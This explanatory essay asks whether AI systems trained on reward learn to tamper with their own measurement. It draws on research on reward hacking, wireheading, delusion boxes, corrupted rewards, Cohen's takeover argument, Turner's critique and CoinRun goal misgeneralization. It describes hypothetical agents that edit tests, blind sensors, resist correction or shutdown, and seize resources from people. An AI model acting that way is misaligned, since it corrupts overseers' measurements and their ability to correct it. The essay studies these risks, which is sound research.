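# Would an AI trained only to maximise reward learn to remove the sources of its own error?

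## What it would mean for a system to remove its own errors

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by giving the results of its actions a numerical score, then adjusting the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it for programs that play games, steer robots, answer questions and write software. A well-known weakness is that a system can score highly by means its designers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Many reward hacks are harmless, but some interfere with the scoring itself, as when a program rewrites the test meant to check its work. AI safety researchers have worried for years that a sufficiently capable system trained only on a score would learn to tamper with its scoring routinely.

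### How training on reward works

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions, and today it is usually a neural network. The grader is whatever produces the score, which can be a program, a suite of tests, a second neural network or a person. The reward is the number that training uses to make the behaviour that earned it more or less likely. The measurement process consists of the grader and the sensors, logs and other machinery that often sit between what the system did and the recorded number.

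Hasegawa-Johnson's university lecture slides, *Reward Hacking*, contrast reinforcement learning with supervised learning, where the system receives examples with the right answers attached. Reinforcement learning is slower because the system has to try actions, but it can find strategies that its teachers did not know. His example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaGo learned partly by imitating published games and partly by playing against other versions of itself, with the rules of Go determining who won. Most observers thought move 167 in its second game against Lee Sedol was a mistake. Later analysis suggested that the move had made a win by very few points much more likely, as one would expect of a policy rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

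A conversation has no winner, so language models need another kind of grader. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right]$$

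where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer drawn from the policy $\pi$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $r$ the reward model's score. In words: adjust the parameters until the average score is as high as possible. Replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, and the same formula describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and coding. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the training step. The model produces several candidate solutions to one question, a verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and a small change to the parameters raises the likelihood of the solutions that passed and lowers that of the ones that failed. Then comes the next question.

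Developers have a reason to prefer automatic checks where they are available. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with rewards for correct final answers and a prescribed format. It reports avoiding learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had been vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives similar advice, because a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that a policy can exploit. However, open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such automatic check, and even a check is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the designers want. Passing tests is a proxy for working code, as Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, much as user ratings are a proxy for helpful conversation.

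Whatever the grader, the update receives a piece of behaviour and a reward. If the reward does not distinguish solving the problem from passing by a trick, nothing else in the update does, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat whichever it did.

### Where error comes from

Statistics offers a way to ask what a perfect score would take. Suppose an office-cleaning robot has a camera that counts the messes on the floor each evening, and suppose that for now its only job is to forecast that count in the morning. Training scores the robot on the square of the difference between forecast and count. For mornings on which the robot has the same information, the expected error splits into three parts, by a derivation that Pleiss (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, sets out in full:

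$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2] = \underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[f]-\mathbb{E}[Y])^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(f)}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $Y$ is the count and $f$ is the forecast. Squared bias measures how far the average forecast, taken over all the training data the robot might have had, lies from the average count. Variance measures how much the forecast would vary from one set of training data to another. Noise is the variation in the count between mornings that look alike to the robot.

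Say half of all days end with 8 messes and half with 12, so the average count is 10 and the noise is 4. The robot forecasts 12 or 14, equally often, depending on which past days it was trained on. Its average forecast is 13, its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1, so its expected error is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. Better training can remove the squared bias and the variance, but even a perfect forecaster, which predicts 10 every morning, has an expected error of 4.

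The noise that textbooks call irreducible also falls when the forecaster has more information, as Pleiss notes. If the days with 12 messes are the days with meetings, a robot that can see the calendar can forecast every evening exactly, even though nothing about the office has changed. For a fixed set of inputs, the noise falls only if the world changes.

The decomposition also assumes that, given the inputs, the forecast is statistically independent of the outcome, which Maddison identifies as the key fact in *Bias-Variance Decomposition*. This holds if the robot doesn't share its forecasts. If the forecast influences the count, the sum also includes minus twice the covariance of the two. Suppose the staff read the forecast, and leave 12 messes when it is 14 and 8 when it is 12. Pulling the count towards the forecast in this way reduces the expected error from 14 to 10, although neither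 the forecasts nor the counts vary any less than before.

Researchers have recently applied the same split to large language models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a model's error is bias, which they read as consistent pursuit of the wrong thing, and how much is variance, or inconsistency. They generally sampled each question at least thirty times from a fixed model. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance, and Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) attributes much of this result to the measure used. When a model's most common answer is right, the measure counts nearly all the error on that question as variance, however rarely the model errs, so variance's share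 of the error rises as accuracy improves. Four alternative measures of inconsistency fell from the smallest to the largest model in every family tested. Neither paper's results bear on noise, which the set-up assumes to be zero.

### Three routes to a better record

If the robot also has wheels, arms and access to the whole building, it can reduce its recorded error in three ways. It can still forecast better, which gets the error down to 4, or to 0 with the calendar. It can also make the messes easier to forecast by locking the staff out, so that every day ends with none. Or it can interfere with the measurement by putting tape over the camera lens. The camera then counts zero messes, the robot forecasts zero, and the recorded error is zero, but the floor still has 8 or 12 messes.

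| What the robot does | Recorded error | Error against the real number of messes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 12 or 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Forecasts 10 every day | 4 | 4 |
| Locks the staff out, forecasts 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tapes over the lens, forecasts 0 | 0 | 104 |

Training uses only the recorded error. The locked office and the taped lens give equally low recorded errors, and both are lower than the error of the best honest forecast the robot can make without the calendar.

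The cleaning robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where it has the more natural job of cleaning and its reward depends on how few messes it sees. The same acts increase its reward there. Amodei and colleagues imagine the robot disabling its vision, covering messes with opaque material, or hiding from people who might tell it about new kinds of mess. If the robot were instead rewarded for each mess it cleaned up, it would have reason to make more of them.

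Locking people out is not on their list. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) come closer with a hypothetical traffic system whose task is to satisfy its users' preferences. It could give good directions or nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach. *Specification gaming* classes the nudging as manipulation of the objective, because the users' preferences define success. Making the world easier is therefore harder to distinguish from corrupting the measurement when people are involved, since the same person may be part of both the task and the grader.

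### Why an optimiser might take the wrong route

The general argument for expecting interference starts from the fact that reward has to come from somewhere physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, as Amodei and colleagues observe. A system with broad enough reach can in principle act on that place as on any other. The update depends only on the resulting number, so two policies with the same score get the same reinforcement, even if only one of them did the work. But the scores will seldom be equal, because a robot can clean all day and still leave some stains, while taping over its lens takes seconds and yields a perfect record every evening. Optimisation favours the easiest route it can find to a high score, and where the measurement is within reach, that may well be interference. For the agent, in the words of Amodei and colleagues, an exploitable bug is "a valid strategy like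 any other". Greater capability makes the problem worse because it brings more of the measurement process within reach, and an agent that has found an easy source of high reward has no incentive to give it up.

This is a strong argument, but it holds only if interference is possible, is easier than honest work even after allowing for any penalty, and turns up at some point in the search. It doesn't depend on malice or a fault in the learning algorithm.

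Economists know the broader pattern as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a passage quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". The usual modern version, as in Hasegawa-Johnson's slides, is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for using bleach. A robot that cleans well ordinarily uses a lot of bleach, but this one may pour it down the drain to earn the reward.

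Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Selecting on a proxy that correlates imperfectly with the goal will produce some wrong choices even without manipulation, as when a basketball team drafts on height alone. Strong optimisation can also push a system into conditions where the correlation no longer holds. And changing the measure directly may do nothing for the goal, as with the taped lens. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

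A small change in the true values can make a proxy safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a robot with three rooms to clean, where a clean attic is worth 1, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3. A proxy that counts clean rooms ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, even though they are worth 2.5 and the kitchen is worth 3. If the robot has time for only one of these options, maximising the count makes it choose the wrong one. If the bedroom were worth 2, the options would tie at 3. No other pair of choices conflicts, so maximising the count would then do no harm.

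*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) proposes that developers treat it as a warning sign if, during training, the proxy score rises from one step to the next while an independent assessment of the task falls. This check misses exploits present from the start and exploits that raise the score without making the work worse.

### Tampering and sidestepping

The robot that counts rooms hacked its reward without touching any instrument. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking by whether the fault lies in a reward given for the wrong thing or in an environment whose glitches let the agent bypass the challenge. To learn whether systems try to remove the sources of their own error, we need a different distinction, between reward tampering, which changes the measurement process itself, and sidestepping, which leaves that process intact and gets the reward without doing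 the work. The student in Krakovna and colleagues' account who copies another's homework is sidestepping.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, further divide tampering into two kinds. An agent may alter the function that computes the reward, as when a robot rewrites its counting program, or the information that reaches this function, as when a robot tapes over its lens. For software agents, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists edits to a verifier, rewritten scoring scripts and writes to protected files. It separates these from tricks that exploit a shallow check, such as output with just enough structure to pass but no content.

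Some acts are hard to classify as either sidestepping or tampering. A robot that sweeps dirt under a rug leaves the camera, the counting program and the log in working order, which looks like sidestepping. But Everitt and colleagues call it tampering whenever an agent changes, beyond the intended range, how the state of the room relates to what the reward function observes, and hiding dirt under a rug arguably does that. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a system that copies an answer key has shown only that the test was weak, not whether it would also alter the test. We cannot learn that from a tally of "cheating" that combines the two.

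### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the best-scoring policy interferes with the measurement depends on the task and its score, not on learning, and can sometimes be determined mathematically. Everitt and colleagues study this question and state that they leave aside what a trained model comes to pursue.

Training may not find such a policy, because an update can reinforce only behaviour that occurs. If the robot never covers its lens during training, the perfect score available for doing so has no effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true performance that any available policy could produce from the gap that a particular training run encounters, which depends on the search procedure and its budget. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would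 miss, leaving the poorer one closer to the intended outcome. A flaw in the reward can therefore go unexploited for years and start to matter when the algorithm improves. Rogero's survey partly fits this pattern. He reports that simple learners find their hacks more or less by accident, while many of this year's cases look deliberate, but he finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often.

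A robot that learns in training to cover its lens may or may not be aiming at the score. One robot might cover the lens out of something like habit, because training reinforced that movement. Another might do it because it represents the count as what determines its reward. Nobody could tell them apart in the training office. But if the count came from a pressure sensor in the floor instead of the camera, the first robot would keep covering the lens, even though this no longer affected its reward, while the second would start looking for the sensor. Researchers disagree about which kind of robot ordinary training tends to produce. Even a robot that cares only about its count may clean very well if it has no way to get at the instruments or keep the staff out.

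## Formal results on when tampering is the best policy

Suppose the cleaning robot faces a camera inspection every evening and earns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If it works honestly, it passes with probability $p$. It could instead spend $k$ days getting at the camera, fail every inspection in the meantime, and then pass every evening for ever. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward $n$ days away by $g^n$, where the discount factor $g$ lies between 0 and 1. Honest work is then worth $p/(1-g)$ in total and tampering is worth $g^k/(1-g)$, so tampering is the better policy whenever

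$$g^k > p.$$

The table below gives the thresholds if gaining access to the camera takes five days. The last column converts the discount factor into a rough horizon, which is how far ahead a reward can be and still count for much.

| Chance of passing honestly | Tampering wins if $g$ exceeds | Rough horizon, $1/(1-g)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 8 days |
| 0.9 | 0.979 | 48 days |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 500 days |

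A robot that fails half its inspections needs to look only a little more than a week ahead to gain from tampering, while one that fails one in a hundred needs to look more than a year ahead. The robot therefore has more to gain from tampering when its task is hard and its horizon is long. A fully myopic robot, with $g = 0$, never tampers if it would lose even one day's chance of a pass by doing so.

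Tampering can be the best policy even for a myopic robot if it increases reward immediately. With $k = 0$ the condition becomes $1 > p$, which holds for any robot that sometimes fails. A coding model whose training scores each attempt once, at the end, is close to this case, because it can edit the test file before submitting without losing any earlier reward.

The risk of failure affects the result more than the delay does. If the attempt fails with probability $c$ and the owners then scrap the robot, tampering beats ordinary work only when $g^k(1-c) > p$. For a robot that passes nine inspections in ten, a one-in-ten chance of failure means that tampering never beats ordinary work, whatever the horizon. The same calculation applies to making the world easier. If locking the staff out takes $k$ days and raises the chance of a pass from $p$ to $q$, it beats ordinary work when $g^k q > p$.

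### Variance and capped scores

Such a robot does not tamper in order to get rid of uncertainty, because a maximiser of expected reward is indifferent to variance as such. Earning 0.9 every day is as good to it as earning 1 on nine days in ten and 0 on the other. If the robot earned 1 for each mess it cleaned, without limit, it would choose an equal chance of 0 or 30 over a certain 10.

Variance matters when the score penalises it. The forecasting robot of the previous section is penalised by the square of its error, so noise in the mess count lowers even a perfect forecaster's score by 4 a day on average. Locking the staff out removes that penalty.

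A cap on the score has a similar effect. If the robot earns nothing for messes beyond the tenth, the gamble is worth only 5, so the certain 10 is better. A pass mark is such a cap. A robot that already passes 99 inspections in 100 can gain at most 0.01 a day, all of it from removing the remaining chance of failure.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked which kinds of ideal agent would tamper if tampering carried no penalty. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected value, though no computer could run it in full. Each agent observes the world through a delusion box, which passes observations through unchanged until the agent reprograms it to output something else. Ring and Orseau compared four agents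 that differ only in what they maximise and over what horizon.

The reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward to 1 and leaves the rest of its observations alone. Ring and Orseau calculate that it does so, at the latest, when its confidence that the box exists exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the box. This threshold is two thirds for an agent that expects 0.5 and about 0.91 for one that expects 0.9. As in the break-even sum, the more reward an agent expects without tampering, the less it gains by tampering.

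A goal-seeking agent judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, and it values reaching the goal sooner. It therefore uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success.

The prediction-seeking agent bears most directly on whether a system would remove the sources of its own error, because it scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next input. It programs the box to feed it a predictable sequence and never observes the world again. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent makes fewer mistakes in learning that the box exists than in learning how the complicated world behind it works, so it discovers the box before it can predict the world well. The box also acts on the very next input, so even a myopic predictor would gain from using it, whereas most experiments on myopic learners have given them tools that take longer to act.

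Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box. It gains by ruling out hypotheses about the world, which it does fastest when its predictions are wrong, and it can learn very little from a sequence it programmed itself.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with its box set to give a reward of 1 can lose reward only if something replaces its program, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder problem, because to watch for threats it must let in real observations, some of which it will fail to predict.

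Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" and "arguments", not as theorems. Using their box carries no penalty, always works and attracts no attention, so it would be surprising if a reward maximiser left it alone. The comparison between the agents is more informative, because the three that use the box all have scores that depend only on their inputs, and nothing guarantees that those inputs reflect the world. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds by defining the agent's goal over its model of the world instead. (Wireheading is an older name for an agent's manipulation of its own reward signal.) This requires an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

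### Rewards that the agent cannot check

An agent can end up with a false reward without setting out to deceive itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents that see only an observed reward, which in some states differs from the true reward the designers have in mind. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows all the facts.

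If corruption can take any form, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there is a possible mirror world in which each state is worth 1 minus its original value and the corruption hides the change. The agent gets the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. For example, suppose the readings are 1 for standing in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. If the readings are correct, those are the true values, but in the mirror world the shower is worth 0 and the cakes 0.2. A robot that showers gets 1 in one world and 0 in the other, and a robot that bakes gets 0.8 and 0.2. Every policy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so no policy's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst policy.

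Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They then make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and that states with high true reward are common. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises its best estimate of true reward, using observed reward only as evidence. Even so, on some problems both agents do almost as badly as possible. Their long-run regret per step is $1 - 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that the designers have not made safe. With a hundred such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

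The failure of the agent that weighs evidence is the more troubling of the two. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) had proposed an agent that uses reward to learn what is valuable, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to wirehead. The later result suggests that removing the incentive is not enough. The robot has no incentive to be fooled, but it can learn the value of the shower only by standing in it, where the sensor is wrong.

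One remedy is to let the agent learn a state's reward from a different state, for instance by asking a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if it can learn about each state from at least one safe state. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, reports about each state from more than $2q$ states also suffice, because the true reports then outnumber the false ones.

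Everitt and colleagues' other remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the state with the highest. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This bound depends on good states being common and corrupt ones rare, and they describe the general version as unsuitable for practical use. Just adding random actions to an ordinary learner may not help, since many different actions can lead to the same corrupt state.

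### Almost every proxy is hackable

Corruption in this sense covers any gap between observed and true reward, whether it comes from tampering or from a badly chosen measure. Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the source of the three-room example, ask when such a gap can matter. They call a proxy hackable if, for some pair of available policies, switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy score and lowers the expected true reward. In symbols, with $J$ for expected reward, there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

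$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

Their main theorem concerns agents that can choose actions at random with any probabilities. For such agents, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same expected reward. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If neither reward is constant and the two rank policies differently, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

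The cleaning robot example shows how demanding this is. With the attic worth 1, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 3, counting clean rooms was a safe proxy as long as the robot didn't randomise. If it instead cleans the kitchen with probability 0.6 and otherwise does nothing, its expected true value is 1.8 and its expected count is 0.6. Always cleaning just the attic has a true value of 1 and a count of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the count but lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable.

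But both of those policies are poor. If the robot has time either for the kitchen or for the other two rooms, cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the highest count and is worth 3, as much as cleaning the kitchen. A hackable proxy can therefore have a good optimum. The theorem rules out a guarantee that every gain in the proxy is harmless, but it doesn't prove that strong optimisation ends badly. Skalse and colleagues also prove that unhackable pairs of non-constant rewards always exist if the agent chooses from a finite set of policies.

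### Designs that remove the incentive

Better measures would narrow the gap that Skalse and colleagues describe, but they would not stop an agent from tampering with the measurement. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws this distinction and concludes that wireheading calls for architectures that prevent agents from gaining control of their reward signals.

Everitt and colleagues analysed such architectures in their paper distinguishing tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. They use causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the agent's decisions, facts about the world and rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to control something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions to that thing and on to a reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one such path runs through the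 reward function itself, because an action today can change the program that computes tomorrow's reward.

The remedy for this path is current-RF optimisation, which Everitt, Kumar and Hutter recommend as a clear design principle in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The agent predicts the outcomes of its actions but evaluates them with its current reward function. Suppose the robot considers rewriting its counting program to always return zero. It predicts a floor with 8 messes, applies the current program to that prediction and gets 8, so it would gain nothing from the rewrite.

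Taping over the lens would still work, because the present program also returns zero when it receives a black image. To prevent this, the agent's reward must depend on what it believes about the room, not on what the camera shows. A robot that has just taped over its lens still believes there are messes on the floor. This solution is close to Hibbard's proposal and has the same weakness, since the reward is only as accurate as the agent's beliefs.

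As a side effect, current-RF optimisation gives the robot a reason to stop its designers from correcting its reward function. After a correction, it would pursue a different goal, which is a bad outcome judged by its current goal. Designers can remove that reason by making the robot plan as if its reward function will never change, but it will then plan badly when a change is coming.

These designs also assume an agent that plans explicitly, with a reward function that engineers can attach to its predictions. Ordinary training makes a model more likely to edit a test when such an edit has produced a recorded pass, whatever the model believed about its code.

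### From controlling reward to securing it

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would work out that its reward can differ from what its designers care about. They imagine a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is. A camera reads the display, and a computer passes the reading to the agent as its reward. As Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, the box removes the difficulty of measuring what we want, so any remaining problem comes from getting the number to the agent.

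The agent's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well. The distal hypothesis is that its reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. The argument that the agent will settle on the proximal hypothesis and act on it needs several assumptions.

The first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do. Cohen gives the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess early what each game rewards, test the guess and then exploit it. He accepts that a policy for a narrow task might do well without such reasoning.

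The next assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain, testing which is true is a waste of time. If the two are similarly plausible and many rewards remain, a test that sacrifices little reward is worthwhile.

Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates this assumption. A likely candidate is the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It considers a range of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model under which that plan does worst. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain by testing whether wireheading works. The pessimistic agent does not run this test, because on a benign model wireheading displeases its operators and earns little reward. Cohen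 does not expect normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce such an agent without a special effort.

The argument then assumes that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the distal hypothesis. This seems false for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a story about the Earth and a computer that simulates chess. Cohen thinks the assumption is more plausible for an agent that must understand cameras and computers anyway. An interviewer suggested putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera a few times during training, to teach the agent that such readings do not count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a way to tell the agent this, such as a button that marks a reading as false. The agent could then adopt a slightly more complicated proximal hypothesis, that reward equals the camera's reading whenever nobody is pressing the button.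 He agreed that enough measures of this kind might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated to consider, and said he would like researchers to look into this.

The argument also assumes that the agent loses little by running the test. The agent can put a paper showing a different number between the box and the camera and see which number it receives. It receives the number on the paper, which refutes the distal hypothesis. The agent's conclusion is correct, because the computer does deliver the camera's reading as the reward.

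The agent described so far aims to keep a high number in front of its camera, and a strip of paper with a 1 on it would seem to be enough. The argument that this leads to catastrophe depends on reward being capped at 1. Once the agent receives 1 at every step, it can improve only by making an interruption less likely. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the things that might damage the camera. More energy can always reduce those risks a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy there is. This part of the argument assumes that an agent can gain that much power, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for it.

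How far the agent goes depends on how much reward it loses by protecting itself. Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its chance of maximal reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. If the agent earns 1 a year and a failure would eliminate all of its reward, the improvement is worth $9\times10^{-7}\times10^{6}$, or 0.9 of one year's reward. An agent that cares about only the next fifty years gains 0.000045 of a year's reward from it. If building defences interrupts reward even briefly, the second agent stops early. But if building them loses no reward at all, both agents keep building, and Cohen notes that spending energy doesn't reduce an agent's reward unless someone makes it do so. Cohen and Hutter therefore suggest banning agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include people.

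Another interviewer objected that an agent able to take over the world could more easily alter its own code. Cohen replied that people would switch off an agent that merely set its reward to the maximum in memory, so a quick hack would not secure the reward for long. This reply also assumes a long horizon, since the quick hack is enough for an agent that cares only about today.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about human interference without assuming anything about reward. Clark considers an agent that treats its goal as settled, sees no value in being corrected, and has a goal that does not depend on its overseers' welfare. Such an agent can expect to achieve less of its goal if people might override it, so anything that makes an override less likely has some value to the agent. Clark discusses an objection by Gallow, who argues from decision theory that randomly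 selected desires only bias an agent towards certain choices. Gallow would give no better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. Clark replies that an early shutdown makes an agent achieve less of any goal that takes time.

The reply fits an agent whose goal is an endless run of high camera readings. Clark concedes that it establishes only the direction of the incentive, not its size, and so does not predict behaviour. The conclusion can also reverse for an agent that is uncertain about its objective, since the agent may learn something about what it should be doing from people's decision to override it.

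### What the proofs leave open

The numbers in the break-even formula depend on the particular installation, including whether reaching the camera takes five days or one keystroke and how likely the owners are to notice, so no theorem can supply them. Clark cites a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. But engineers do not draw reward functions at random, so the theorem cannot establish what is optimal under the one they chose.

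The policy that training produces can also differ from the best policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that tabular Q-learning, a simple algorithm that stores an estimated value for every action in every state, converges in the limit to the policy that maximises observed reward. It converges only if it keeps trying every action in every state, including those that tamper. A large neural network trained for a limited time has no such guarantee, and may neither find the best policy nor come to aim at reward.

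In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar tried to narrow this gap by assuming that the agent learns some goal consistent with its training, which is a weaker assumption than optimality. According to Clark, they argue that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. They ran no experiments, and they take for granted that training gives the agent a goal at all.

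## Whether a system trained on reward comes to aim at reward

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training on reward does not usually produce a reward optimiser, by which he meant an agent that reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather leave the floor dirty and get full reward than clean it and get none.

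### Turner's argument

Turner first noted that in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely, the policy need never receive the reward. Suppose the cleaning robot earns a reward whenever it drops rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of its network that were active at the time, which recognised the rubbish and moved the arm. The update itself adds neither a representation of the reward nor a desire for it.

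If the robot already thought about reward while binning rubbish, training could strengthen that thought too. But Turner asked why an early policy would have such a thought. In a room with blue walls, a thought about the walls would accompany reward just as reliably, yet nobody expects the robot to make blue walls its goal.

Training also can't reinforce tampering that never occurs. The guarantee for Q-learning requires trying every action, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. Turner compared the situation to a drug on the far side of the world, which doesn't make people addicts just because taking it would be rewarding. He accepted that a robot that happened to press its own reward button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and he advised keeping the button out of reach until the robot could foresee the effects of pressing it.

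Turner expected the robot to refuse to press the reward button once it could foresee the consequences. By then, training has given it a tendency to put rubbish in bins. It predicts that pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then bin less rubbish, so it leaves the button alone. Turner expected most of the aims that training might instil to lead to this reasoning, which current-RF optimisation builds in by design.

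Turner argues that training can select policies for high reward without producing policies that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that optimise for it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that seek red objects just as much as agents that seek reward.

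The point about exploration is strongest when tampering takes a long and unlikely series of actions. It is weaker for a coding model, whose tests often sit in the same folder as the code it is editing, so over many attempts it will probably change them sometimes. The expected refusal to tamper requires a policy that has settled aims and consults them before acting, and a policy made up of a bundle of habits might not do that.

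Turner limited his claim to policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the world, and he accepted that AIXI, the idealised agent of the previous section, would seize its reward. The forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply by the essayist Gwern, who held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The disagreement is partly about planning. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, searches for moves that lead to a win, which looks much like aiming at reward. Turner doubts that search guided by a neural network makes a system a reward optimiser, and suspects that the answer depends on how much of the system's computation is search done while choosing an action.

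### The agent that ran right

An agent rewarded for one thing can learn to aim at another, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. In the game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

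During training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward could not determine which aim the agent learned. Going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues also considered whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, but their further experiments better supported the explanation that it had learned to move right.

The agent's success rate can hide this. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

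In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, agents were rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were useless and the delay reduced their discounted reward. The agents had learned to pursue keys, which had only been a means to reward.

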